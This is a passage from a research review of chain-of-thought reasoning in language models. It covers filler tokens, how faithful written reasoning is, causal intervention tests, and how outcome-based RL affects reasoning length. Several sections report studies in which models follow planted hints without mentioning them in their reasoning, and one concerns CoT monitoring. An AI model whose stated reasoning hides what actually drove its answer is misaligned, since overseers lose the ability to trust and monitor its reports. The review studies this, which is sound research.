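For DeepSeek V3, the evidence strongly supports the extra-computation explanation. The other two explanations don't predict that the intermediate values will appear at the dots, or that changing a few particular dots will shift the answer towards a particular number. But the transplants seldom replaced the answer completely, so it is unclear how much of the 30-point gain on the equations comes from the values at the dots. The incomplete replacement is partly to be expected, since the model could still attend to the original question at the answer's position.

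Filler placed before the question did nothing for the models that Brauer and colleagues tested. For Opus 4.5 on multiplication, it added 1.6 points, compared with 8.9 when placed after the question. This is further evidence that the gain does not come from a general change in the model's manner or from the answer appearing later in the text, since filler before the question should have those effects too. Telling Opus 4.5 about the filler made no difference, so the model was not simply following an instruction to use it.

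One experiment with Qwen3-235B suggests that filler can help even when the model can't use it to work on the question. Without worked examples, counting as filler raised the model's accuracy on multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9%. Baherwani and colleagues then blocked the filler positions from reading any earlier text, and accuracy was still 60.7%. The blocked positions held no information about the numbers to be multiplied, so no work on the question could have taken place there. In another set of runs, where accuracy without filler was only 41.8%, the gain also remained when they applied the same block.

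One possible reason is that extra positions take attention away from others, since the weights that an attention head gives to all positions always add up to one. This could help if some of that attention was going to misleading parts of the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Zeru Shi and colleagues, who attributed gains from meaningless tokens to a shift in the network's internal activity and reproduced the gains by changing that activity directly.

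But there is some evidence that the same model works on the question during the filler in another task, counting variables in code. Filler made of animal names helped a lot on this task, and Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. Baherwani and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the correct answer from the vectors at the filler tokens. At layer 75, the classifier was right 70% of the time with animal names and 55% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing. The vectors therefore contained information about the answer, but this doesn't show that the model used it.

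They also copied vectors from runs with animals into runs with Fibonacci numbers. Copying in the first 30 layers recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy. This is less informative than it seems because a vector in the earliest layers still largely represents the token itself, so copying it is close to swapping the filler. From layer 70 on, copying recovered nothing, perhaps because the relevant information had already reached the answer's position.

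Each explanation may therefore be right for different models and tasks. A direct test would be to prevent the dots from attending to the question when the model solves the systems of equations. If DeepSeek V3 kept its 30-point gain, extra computation could not be the main cause.

### Why a short chain of steps can gain from dots

The theorems' limits apply only as problems grow without bound, so they do not prevent a network with about 60 layers, such as DeepSeek V3, from computing four steps in sequence. The equations are therefore not a counterexample to the theory, even though each step needs the result of the one before and dots add no serial depth. DeepSeek V3 failed on 69% of these problems without filler, but probably not because it had too few layers.

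A shortage of positions is a more likely cause. Without filler, the last few positions do most of the work of picking out the right variables, ignoring irrelevant ones and keeping several numbers separate. With dots, the network can store these numbers at different positions and in several copies. The logit lens results fit this account, because the values formed in the same order across layers with and without dots.

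Extra positions can also shorten a calculation. In the example above, a network could combine the two equations into 4·bec − 71 before looking up bec, and then compute 200 − 71 = 129. Different dots could prepare such combinations in parallel, as in the pairwise method for the cups. DeepSeek V3 does not seem to rely on this shortcut, since the middle variable's value (79 in the example) was usually easy to find at the dots.

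If this account is right, dots should help less when a problem needs more steps than the network can fit into one pass. On Baherwani and colleagues' nested arithmetic task, none of the seven open models gained more than 1.5 points from counting, while Opus 4.5 gained 11. The open models may have lacked usable depth or been too weak at the task for any filler to help. On all three tasks in the study, the gains from filler were small compared with those from a written chain of reasoning.

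## Whether the written reasoning explains the answer

A written chain can raise accuracy without correctly describing how the model reached its answer. An answer causally depends on a written step if changing the step changes the answer. Causal dependence can occur with or without faithfulness, which is the degree to which a chain states what produced the answer, and a chain can also be faithful without the answer depending on it.

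Suppose someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Chicago. A large model can recall Illinois and then Springfield in a single pass. If it then writes "Chicago is in Illinois, and the capital of Illinois is Springfield", it has faithfully described the steps it took. But changing "Illinois" to "Ohio" in that text may not change its answer, because it had already found the answer before writing the text.

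For the opposite case, suppose the prompt for a hard exam question mentions that a professor favours option B. The model writes arguments for B and answers B because of them, but the chain never mentions the professor. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* explains many unfaithful chains in this way. A hint can bias the many small choices a model makes as it writes, while each sentence still looks plausible.

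Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, require three properties of a faithful chain. It is sufficient if the chain alone leaves little uncertainty about the answer. It is complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the chain is known. It is necessary if the answer changes when the chain does. They note that these properties are logically independent. Even a chain with all three may not name its causes. In the professor example, once the chain has argued for B, the prompt doesn't help predict the answer, so the chain counts as complete.

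### Hints that the chain leaves out

Most evidence of omitted causes comes from experiments in which researchers plant a cause themselves. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as worked examples in which the correct option always came first. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. Yanda Chen and colleagues extended the method to reasoning models in 2025. It works as follows:

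1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. The researchers keep only the cases where the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. A second language model reads each of these chains and judges whether it acknowledges using the hint. The share that do is the faithfulness rate.

In many of Chen and colleagues' settings, models that used a hint revealed it less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, March 2026), a larger study, gives their overall rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. It tested 12 open models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The hints included a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, and an answer key obtained without permission. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's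 Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters a model used per token explained little of the difference. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases but their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%.

The measured rates depend heavily on how the test is run and scored. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Claude Sonnet 4 judged 53.9% of the chains with professor hints faithful. A keyword search, with three other models judging unclear cases, put the share at 97.3%, because any mention of the professor was enough to count as faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other.

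Young also searched the chains and the final responses separately for keywords. About 87.5% of the chains acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the responses did. Young takes this as evidence that models suppress what they recognise internally. A simpler possibility is that a short response leaves out most of the chain, including the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that omission may also reflect incomplete reporting. They tested three small models and generated many chains for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the other two models. Generating more chains hardly increased the chance of a mention when the hint was in metadata or in black squares beside the options. This standard is generous because a user normally sees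 only one chain, which is no more informative if another chain mentions the hint.

Their stronger result came from separating the part of a hint's effect that passes through the chain from the part that reaches the answer directly. Some of the effect passed through the chain even when the chain didn't mention the hint. In those cases the model used its chain, as in the professor example, even though the chain left out a cause of the answer.

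### Answers settled before the reasoning

A chain can also justify an answer the model has already settled on. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such answers in five models with up to 9 billion parameters. They took the vector at the last token before the chain, averaged it over questions the model went on to answer "yes", and subtracted the average for "no". They then scored each new question by how closely its vector matched this difference.

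If the answer can be read before the model writes its reasoning, a question the model ends up answering "yes" should score higher than one it ends up answering "no". This held for at least about 99% of pairs when the task was to spot anachronisms, but for only 69% to 88% on logical deduction, depending on the model. Chains of thought also helped most on deduction, where they raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. The answer seems to be fixed in advance mainly on tasks the models can do without a chain.

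Cox and colleagues then added the difference vector to the network's activity at every token of the chain. This flipped answers more often than adding a random vector of the same size. In one case the model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi was a basketball player. In other cases the stated facts were correct but the conclusion did not follow. Because the researchers added the vector throughout the chain, the result shows that this direction can influence the answer, but not that its value before the chain had already fixed the answer.

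A model can also change an early answer to follow a chain that it doesn't need. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain with three dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted a chain containing a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions, even though chains had raised average accuracy on those questions by only about one percentage point.

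Larger reasoning models show a similar split. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from partial chains. They trained a classifier on the network's vectors, forced the model to answer early, and asked another language model to predict the answer from the text so far. On MMLU, the classifier and the forced answers were accurate from the start, but the model reading the text could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA, all three methods began near chance. For DeepSeek-R1, the three then improved together, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote. For GPT-OSS-120B, predictions from the text lagged somewhat behind those from the vectors even on GPQA.

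Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model keeps writing as if undecided after the classifier can already predict its answer. But they found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the classifier's prediction shifted a lot. So these passages were more than a habit of style, although they did not reliably occur at the same point as the shifts.

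Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that reasoning models often go from changeable guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the chain ends. Later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged, but they could still be useful. For example, a check that corrects one answer in 20 has no visible effect in the other 19 chains.

### Cutting chains short and inserting mistakes

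Researchers don't need access to the network's vectors to test whether its answer causally depends on the written reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tests. In one method, early answering, they cut the chain off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence as after the full chain, the remaining sentences did not determine it.

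The experimenters also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. One problem said that 30% of an imaginary population own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages to get 7.2%. The experimenters then changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the answer options, and chose 4.67%.

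The table shows four of the tests. The scores for early answering and inserted mistakes are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over different points in the chain.

| Test | Early answering | Inserted mistakes | Accuracy without chain (%) | Accuracy with chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
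| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

Answers can evidently depend on the chain without becoming much more accurate. LogiQA had the second-highest dependence of the eight tests, but the chain raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. On HellaSwag, answers depended somewhat on the chain, and the chain made them worse.

### Replacing a step inside the network

Text edits do not show how a change reaches the answer. Activation patching gives more control, because it copies vectors from one run of the network into another. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, applied it to Qwen3 models in September 2026. The prompt listed facts about invented names, along the lines of "the teacher of Blick is Grunkum", and the model had to follow two to six of these links, writing down each name it reached. The test then went as follows:

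1. The experimenters changed one fact in the prompt so that one step led to a different name, and ran the model again.
2. They copied the vectors at that name, from one layer, to the position of the original name in the original run. The text there still showed the original name.
3. The model continued from that point. A step counted as causally used only if the final answer changed to the one that the new name implied.

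Since the experimenters knew which answer to expect, they could tell a real effect from a general disturbance. In Qwen3-4B, patching layer 8 of 36 produced the expected answer for 76.9% of steps. Copying the same vectors to a random position did so in only 11.3% of cases, while editing the name in the text did so in 88.2%. The gap between editing the text and patching was widest for the shortest problems, at 20 percentage points for two links and 7 for six.

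Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate what they call causal faithfulness, which here means causal dependence. But the patch may be a weaker intervention than a text edit, because the lower layers still hold the original name and later tokens can attend to it. Even patching the changed fact in the prompt, which the experimenters treat as the upper limit for their method, worked in only 83% of cases, fewer than the text edits did. A model that rereads an edited step is also using the chain as it normally does.

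The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its steps. Its rate fell from 68% with two links to 30% with six, while the rate for Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79%.

### Whether dependence grows with difficulty

In the same month, Jia and Mu (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took chains that had led to correct answers, put a false statement or number into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were then wrong, with the model's normal percentage accuracy in brackets. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

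| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

False steps led Gemma and Llama to wrong answers more often on tests that were harder for the model. The type of edit does not explain this, since changing numbers led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. Within MMLU, where the format is always the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% for school psychology to 53.7% for general facts about the world. Jia and Mu conclude that the answer comes to depend on the chain as problems approach the limit of what the model can do. The figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, since people who checked a random sample put it at 24%, though that was still above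 their figures for the other two tests.

The decline in Qwen3-1.7B doesn't fit this pattern, and the difference between patching and text edits can't explain it. The model scored only 9 to 19 points higher on text edits than on patching, so its text-edit score must also have fallen, from at least 77% with two links to at most 49% with six.

Part of the explanation may be that the experiments count different outcomes. Jia and Mu count any wrong answer after an edit, but on a hard problem a model may answer wrongly even if it ignored the edit. They also found that continuations with wrong answers reused more of the inserted text, so such errors cannot explain the whole effect. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane count only the exact answer they predicted, so a model that uses the patched step but makes an error on a later link fails the test. Difficulty therefore tends to raise Jia and Mu's score and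 lower Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's, even if the model's dependence on the written reasoning stays the same.

The tasks also differ. A model may know the answer to an easy exam question without its chain, but it cannot have memorised facts about invented names. So the results do not strictly contradict each other. Jia and Mu's pattern, in which answers depend more on the chain when problems are harder, is plausible where easy questions have a shortcut that hard ones lack. But Qwen3-1.7B appears to be an exception to it as a general rule.

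### Weaknesses of the causal tests

Both experiments kept only problems that the model had first answered correctly. This left Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane with 224 of 250 runs for the larger model but only 120 for the smaller one, so they compared the models on different selections of problems. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, worked out how much such a filter can distort a score. Let C be 1 if the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the model responds correctly to a change. The filter then raises the measured rate of correct responses by

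Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1),

where Cov(A, C) is the covariance, which is positive if the two tend to go together, and P(C = 1) is the model's accuracy. In arithmetic problems, the filter raised the score of GLM-5.3 from 50.7% to 58.1%. The increases for three other models were between 1.6 and 6.0 points, and two of those could be chance. Pan and Pan posed each changed problem as a new task, however, so A partly measures plain ability at arithmetic. The formula applies to any such test, but the size of the distortion may be different when experimenters edit the chain itself.

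Error recovery also makes it hard to tell whether a model used its written reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models often notice an inserted mistake and correct it. The final answer is then unchanged, as it would be if the model had ignored its chain, although later passes may rely heavily on the written correction. Jia and Mu tried to separate the two cases, but the share of recovered chains in which the model seemed to ignore the edit ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the judge's instructions. The DeepSeek model's low error rates in their table therefore don't show that it made no use of its chains.

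Deleting a step to test whether it matters can also mislead, because chains often repeat results. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the chains of 16 models. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of a sample of GSM8K problems without a chain and 96% with one, yet removing a single sentence changed its answer in only 1.4% of cases. Basu and Chakraborty call such chains scaffolding, meaning that their structure helps but their particular steps don't matter. But if two sentences contain the same result, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, even though the model needs one of them.

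A model may also write a deleted step again, so *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) generated many continuations from the same point and compared those that contained a certain kind of step with those that did not. Important planning statements tended to reappear after deletion, but deleting them had large effects when they did not reappear. On decision-making tasks, text that the model would not have written itself had smaller and less stable effects than this resampling.

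No independent record of a model's underlying reasoning exists to check any of these measures against, as *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out. The measures can also disagree. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did so in 54.3%. But when Jia and colleagues blocked the final answer from attending to the chain, Qwen3-8B's answers shifted less than the other model's. They treat this as a fault in the blocking measure, because a measure of how sensitive the answer is to each token ranked the models the other way. The result could also mean that Qwen3-8B relies less on its chain, even though it reports more fully what influenced its answers.

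### Useful computation in unfaithful chains

An unfaithful chain can still help the model reach an answer. If each token adds to a written record that training teaches the model to use, the answer must depend on the chain, but the chain doesn't have to list every influence on the answer. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) recommends thinking of the chain less as a narrative of the model's reasoning and more as a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning. In this view, a page of correct algebra is useful even if it omits the remark that made the model try algebra.

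Models can need their written reasoning on hard questions even if they settle the answers to easy ones in advance. When He, Fan and colleagues erased whole chains of reasoning, performance on competition mathematics fell sharply, which shows that the models needed much of what the chains contained, even if the chains left some things out.

Unfaithfulness does mean that a chain can't be read as a complete list of causes. The professor's opinion may have decided the answer even if the chain never mentions the professor. Chains can also omit causes inside the network. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, identified internal features in five small models that were active both when a model answered directly and when it used a chain. Removing these features made the answer less likely, but the chains did not always mention the concepts the features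 represented. Explanations of why chains help are therefore weaker if they are based only on reading the chains.

The usual hints are a poor test of chains that do computational work, because they give the model an answer and leave nothing to compute. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, compared them with hints that the model has to work out. One such hint gives the answer as the letter numbered (X + D) mod 4, counting from A = 0. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26, the remainder is 2 and the answer is C. Across 11 models, the models silently followed simple hints 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose the same option without a hint. For hints that needed computation, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that followed them generally wrote out the calculation. However, the models rarely followed these harder hints, and the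 experiment cannot show whether they were unable to decode them or just less inclined to use them.

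## When training rewards useful steps and when it rewards length

The fourth premise is that training teaches a model to use its intermediate tokens for steps that the answer needs. But models such as R1-Zero are trained with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A response of 5,000 tokens receives a single number, usually 1 or 0, and training uses that number to adjust the probability of every token.

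### How credit reaches tokens that nobody graded

The usual solution is to give every token in a response the same credit. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) traces this choice through DeepSeek's method, in which a program checks the final answer and training spreads the result evenly over the whole text. If a model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, the mistake gets as much credit as the correction. Textbook reinforcement learning would instead estimate the remaining reward at each point and credit each choice for raising that estimate.

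Training can favour useful steps even when every token in an answer gets the same credit, because the model answers the same question many times and useful steps turn up more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose it attempts a multiplication 100 times and gets 50 right. It writes down a carry in 40 of the attempts, and 30 of those are right. If each of those right answers raises the probability of writing the carry by one unit and each wrong one lowers it by one, the probability rises by 20 units overall. The model also writes "let me see" in 40 attempts, but only 20 of those are right, so the probability of that phrase doesn't change.

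This works on average. In a small sample, training can reinforce a useless phrase by luck. It also cannot reinforce a step that the model never tries. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that a model cannot learn from a problem it always gets wrong, because no attempt earns a reward. They tested six models before this kind of training and found that all of them could sometimes reach a correct answer within eight attempts. Nearly all of them, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero, also wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait". Reinforcement learning made such phrases more frequent in R1-Zero, but responses that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

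Samineni and colleagues show that when every token in an answer gets equal credit and the reward is 1 or 0, training amounts to a form of imitation. The model samples its own answers, a program marks them, and the model learns to copy the right ones and avoid the wrong ones. Training explicitly set up this way did about as well on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. The researchers take this as a sign that reinforcement learning may only refine abilities that a model already has. That doesn't follow from the equivalence alone, because a model that imitates its own rare successes over many rounds can end up very different from the original.

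### A method learned from final answers alone

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen in a simple graph puzzle. The prompt lists the links of two separate chains of points, in any order, and then a starting point. The model has to name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. If the chains are A→B→C→D and P→Q→R→S and the starting point is B, the answer is D. The model writes one point after another until it writes D or S, and it gets a reward of 1 if it stops at the right one. The points it writes on the way don't affect the reward.

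If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this puzzle in one pass for every length, and a constant number of intermediate tokens does not help. The proof translates the five-cup puzzle into a question about routes in a graph, and then translates that question into this puzzle. If the model can write any number of intermediate tokens, one layer is enough. At each step, attention finds the link that begins at the newest point, and the layer outputs the point at the other end.

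A network can also earn nearly the full reward inefficiently, by usually stepping backwards, occasionally stepping forwards and almost never jumping to the other chain. It stays on the correct chain but can take arbitrarily many steps to reach the end. The outcome reward does not distinguish this from going straight there. Even so, Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that policy gradient, the family of training methods that raises or lowers token probabilities according to reward, leads a one-layer network to go straight along the chain. The training time grows only polynomially with the length of the chains, and the trained network also handles starting points further from the end than any used in training.

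The proof requires enough easy examples in the training data. Ran-Milo and colleagues measure this by the probability that the starting point lies within s links of the end of its chain. If that probability is large enough for small s, the network learns the method. If it approaches zero as the chains get longer, the network behaves almost exactly as it did before training, even after exponentially many training steps.

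A rough calculation suggests why. If a network jumps to the wrong chain with a probability of 10% at every step, the probability that it is on its original chain after t steps is (1 + 0.8ᵗ)/2, which is 82% after two steps and 50.06% after 30. With 30 steps left, the reward is almost random whatever the network does at any one step, so the pushes cancel out as they did for "let me see". A good step noticeably raises the chance of a reward when only two steps are left. The same lookup works for every link, so what the network learns near the end of a chain also works at the beginning.

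Xu and colleagues likewise found that models needed easier cases before they could learn to trace longer paths without a chain of thought. The proof covers only a simplified one-layer network that starts with slight competence, though Ran-Milo and colleagues report that experiments with Qwen models on mathematics agree with it.

Outcome reward produces valid steps in the graph puzzle, but in the mazes of Valmeekam and colleagues it raised accuracy and left the traces meaningless. The difference is probably whether the network needs the steps to reach the answer. In the graph puzzle, each written point is the input to the next lookup, so a wrong point makes the next lookup start from the wrong place. The maze networks could find a path while writing a useless trace, so rewarding the path did not train them to write better traces.

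### Data and problems that make steps worthwhile

Models learn from ordinary text before they learn from rewards, and that text may already make intermediate steps useful. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why Think Step by Step?*, proposed that steps help when related things appear close together in the training data. A text about a village may mention its district, and a text about the district may mention its country, while hardly any text mentions both the village and the country. A model asked which country the village is in can name the district first, which lets it join two facts it has seen often.

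They tested this with networks of variables that influence one another. Each training example included only some of the variables, and the model later had to estimate how likely one variable was given another that had never appeared in the same example. Writing down the variables in between improved the estimates only when the training examples had grouped variables that directly affect one another. A model trained on such examples and using intermediate steps also needed much less training than one trained on all the variables every time.

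Whether reasoning traces help also depends on the kind of problem. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?*, published by William Tong and Ege Çakar in November 2026, compares models that write reasoning traces with models that answer directly, on a collection of more than 23 million logic statements. Traces helped on tasks with many varied problems that each took a few steps. Direct answers were more accurate, by up to 50 percentage points, on tasks with little variety where each problem took a long chain of steps.

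This is the reverse of what the third premise suggests, since a single pass should struggle most with long chains of steps. Tong and Çakar's explanation is that traces help a model generalise across different problems, but a long trace dilutes the information the model needs for the answer. Huang, Wen and colleagues found the same weakness in their proof about permutations. A network may also learn to solve a narrow family of problems directly at moderate lengths, where the limits on a single pass need not apply. The trace then adds chances for error without adding any depth the network lacked. The graph puzzle avoids the dilution because each step needs only the newest token and one link.

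### Dividing the reward by length

During R1-Zero's training its responses grew steadily longer, and DeepSeek-AI saw this as the model learning to think for longer. Part of the growth may have come from the formula. DeepSeek-AI used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of G responses o₁, …, o_G to each question q and receives rewards R₁, …, R_G. The advantage of a response is its reward compared with the rest of the group, in units of the standard deviation:

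Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Training then adjusts the weights θ to maximise the following objective, as Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, write it:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( rᵢₜ Âᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âᵢ ) ]

Here E is the average over questions and sampled responses, and |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i. The ratio rᵢₜ is the probability of token t under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the response. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so that changing a token's probability too far at once does not improve the objective. Some versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

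At the start of an update every ratio equals 1, so clipping has no effect. Apart from the factor 1/G, the gradient for each token in response i is weighted by Âᵢ/|oᵢ|. In a group of four responses, two right and two wrong, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the shorter answer and −0.001 in the longer one.

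The pushes add up to −1 over the whole response in both cases, but their strength differs at the token where two answers diverge. Suppose two wrong answers begin with the same 99 tokens. One then stops, while the other continues with "Wait" and 900 more tokens and ends with a different wrong answer. Training pushes against stopping ten times as hard as it pushes against "Wait", so the model learns to make its wrong answers longer. Among right answers, training favors the shorter ones, because each of their tokens receives a larger reward.

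The formula doesn't make it obvious which tendency is stronger. Early in training, most responses to hard problems are wrong, which favours longer responses. But the advantages within a group add up to zero, so a rare right answer gets a large one. If one response in eight is right, its advantage is +2.65, against −0.38 for each of the others.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained models with a changed formula, Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by length. It also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to questions that nearly all or nearly none of the responses get right. In the example above, every token in both wrong answers now receives −0.5. A choice counts the same however much text comes after it, without any penalty for length. Wrong answers no longer grew longer and longer during training, and accuracy held up, so that part of the growth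 had done little for the model's reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 43.3% on the 2024 AIME after 27 hours on eight graphics processors.

Samineni and colleagues blame the growth mainly on even credit, combined with the division by length. Liu and colleagues' result suggests the division matters more, because Dr. GRPO still gives every token in a response the same credit. Other research groups had also seen responses grow under different algorithms, but this does not rule out the division as a cause. The formula for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard alternative to GRPO, has no division by length, yet when Liu and colleagues read the code of several popular PPO programs, they found that all of them divided by length anyway. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length and the division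 is harmless.

### Longer answers to problems already solved

Responses also get longer on problems where the formula produces no update. Wu and colleagues collected problems that a model solved in every attempt at the start of training. When every response in a group earns a reward of 1, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so these problems contribute nothing to the update. Responses to them still got longer on average during reinforcement learning, whether or not the problems were in the training set. Supervised training of the same starting model had a similar effect.

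Words such as "however" and "wait" became more frequent at the same time, even on problems that the model always solved, though the increase was larger on problems that it solved less than 60% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the habit spreads from hard problems to easy ones. The model uses the same weights for both, so when training rewards these words on a hard problem, the model becomes more likely to use them on all problems, and each "wait" tends to start a new stretch of reasoning.

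Correlation alone doesn't prove causation, but in the paraphrasing experiment by von Recum and colleagues, a more confident tone shortened several models' reasoning, which supports the last link. Wu and colleagues cannot tell why the hard problems encouraged longer responses. Useful exploration could spread to easy problems through the shared weights, but because they used ordinary GRPO, so could its bias towards long wrong answers.

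Much of the growth may well be useful. A starting point 30 links from the end needs 30 written steps, and Amiri and colleagues' lower bounds imply that no shorthand can entirely remove such growth for problems like parity. If training makes a model attempt harder problems seriously, its average response should lengthen even under a perfect formula. Wu and colleagues' own data are consistent with this, since responses lengthened most on the hard problems. The models that Liu and colleagues trained were also far smaller than R1-Zero, so their experiments don't show how much of R1-Zero's growth was necessary.

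### Training for shorter chains

Training a model to write less is one way to find out how much of its reasoning chain it needs. The obvious method is to subtract from the reward for every extra token, but the goal of shorter responses then competes with the goal of correct answers. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, a method of this general kind called LC-R1 halved the length of a small model's responses on the 2024 AIME and lowered its accuracy from 30.0% to 22.9%.

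Wu and colleagues left the reward alone and cut off only the most extreme responses, on problems that the model had clearly mastered. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers a question 32 times. If any answer is wrong, nothing changes.
2. If all are right, the method computes the mean length and the standard deviation, and sets a limit three standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of 1,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 300, the limit is 1,900.
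3. It cuts any response that exceeds the limit by at least 32 tokens. A response of 2,200 tokens stops at 1,900, before its final answer, and so loses its reward.
4. Ordinary GRPO then does the rest. The group now has 31 right answers and one wrong one, and the cut response has an advantage of about −5.6.

The cuts affected only about 0.5% of responses, but they soon made the model's choice of words almost fixed at points where it might have tried another approach. Wu and colleagues countered this by penalizing abrupt changes to the tokens concerned.

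They applied the method to three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output and capped responses at about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens during training. In the tests, the models could write up to 32,768 tokens. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Model and test | Before | Trained with 4,000 limit | Trained with 8,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 30.0 (15,498) | 43.1 (3,342) | 52.2 (5,151) |
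| 7 billion, AIME 2024 | 55.1 (13,088) | 54.8 (2,958) | 62.6 (4,903) |
| 32 billion, AIME 2024 | 72.4 (10,299) | 65.3 (2,622) | 73.2 (4,151) |
| 32 billion, MATH-500 | 94.3 (3,557) | 94.5 (861) | 95.0 (1,369) |

With the stricter limit, the smallest model wrote 78% less and solved more problems. It had also had more training on mathematics than the original, so the higher scores don't show that brevity itself made it better at mathematics. A fairer comparison is with a 7-billion-parameter model trained using DAPO, a related reinforcement learning method. That model scored 57.6% with 9,983 tokens, while Wu and colleagues' version scored 62.6% with about half as many. The length limits in training must have contributed to the higher score as well as to the shorter answers.

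With the stricter limit, the largest model lost seven percentage points on the AIME but nothing on the easier MATH-500. With the looser limit, it lost nothing on either, and it still wrote about three times as much on the AIME. So most of its original tokens were unnecessary, but the harder problems did need longer chains.

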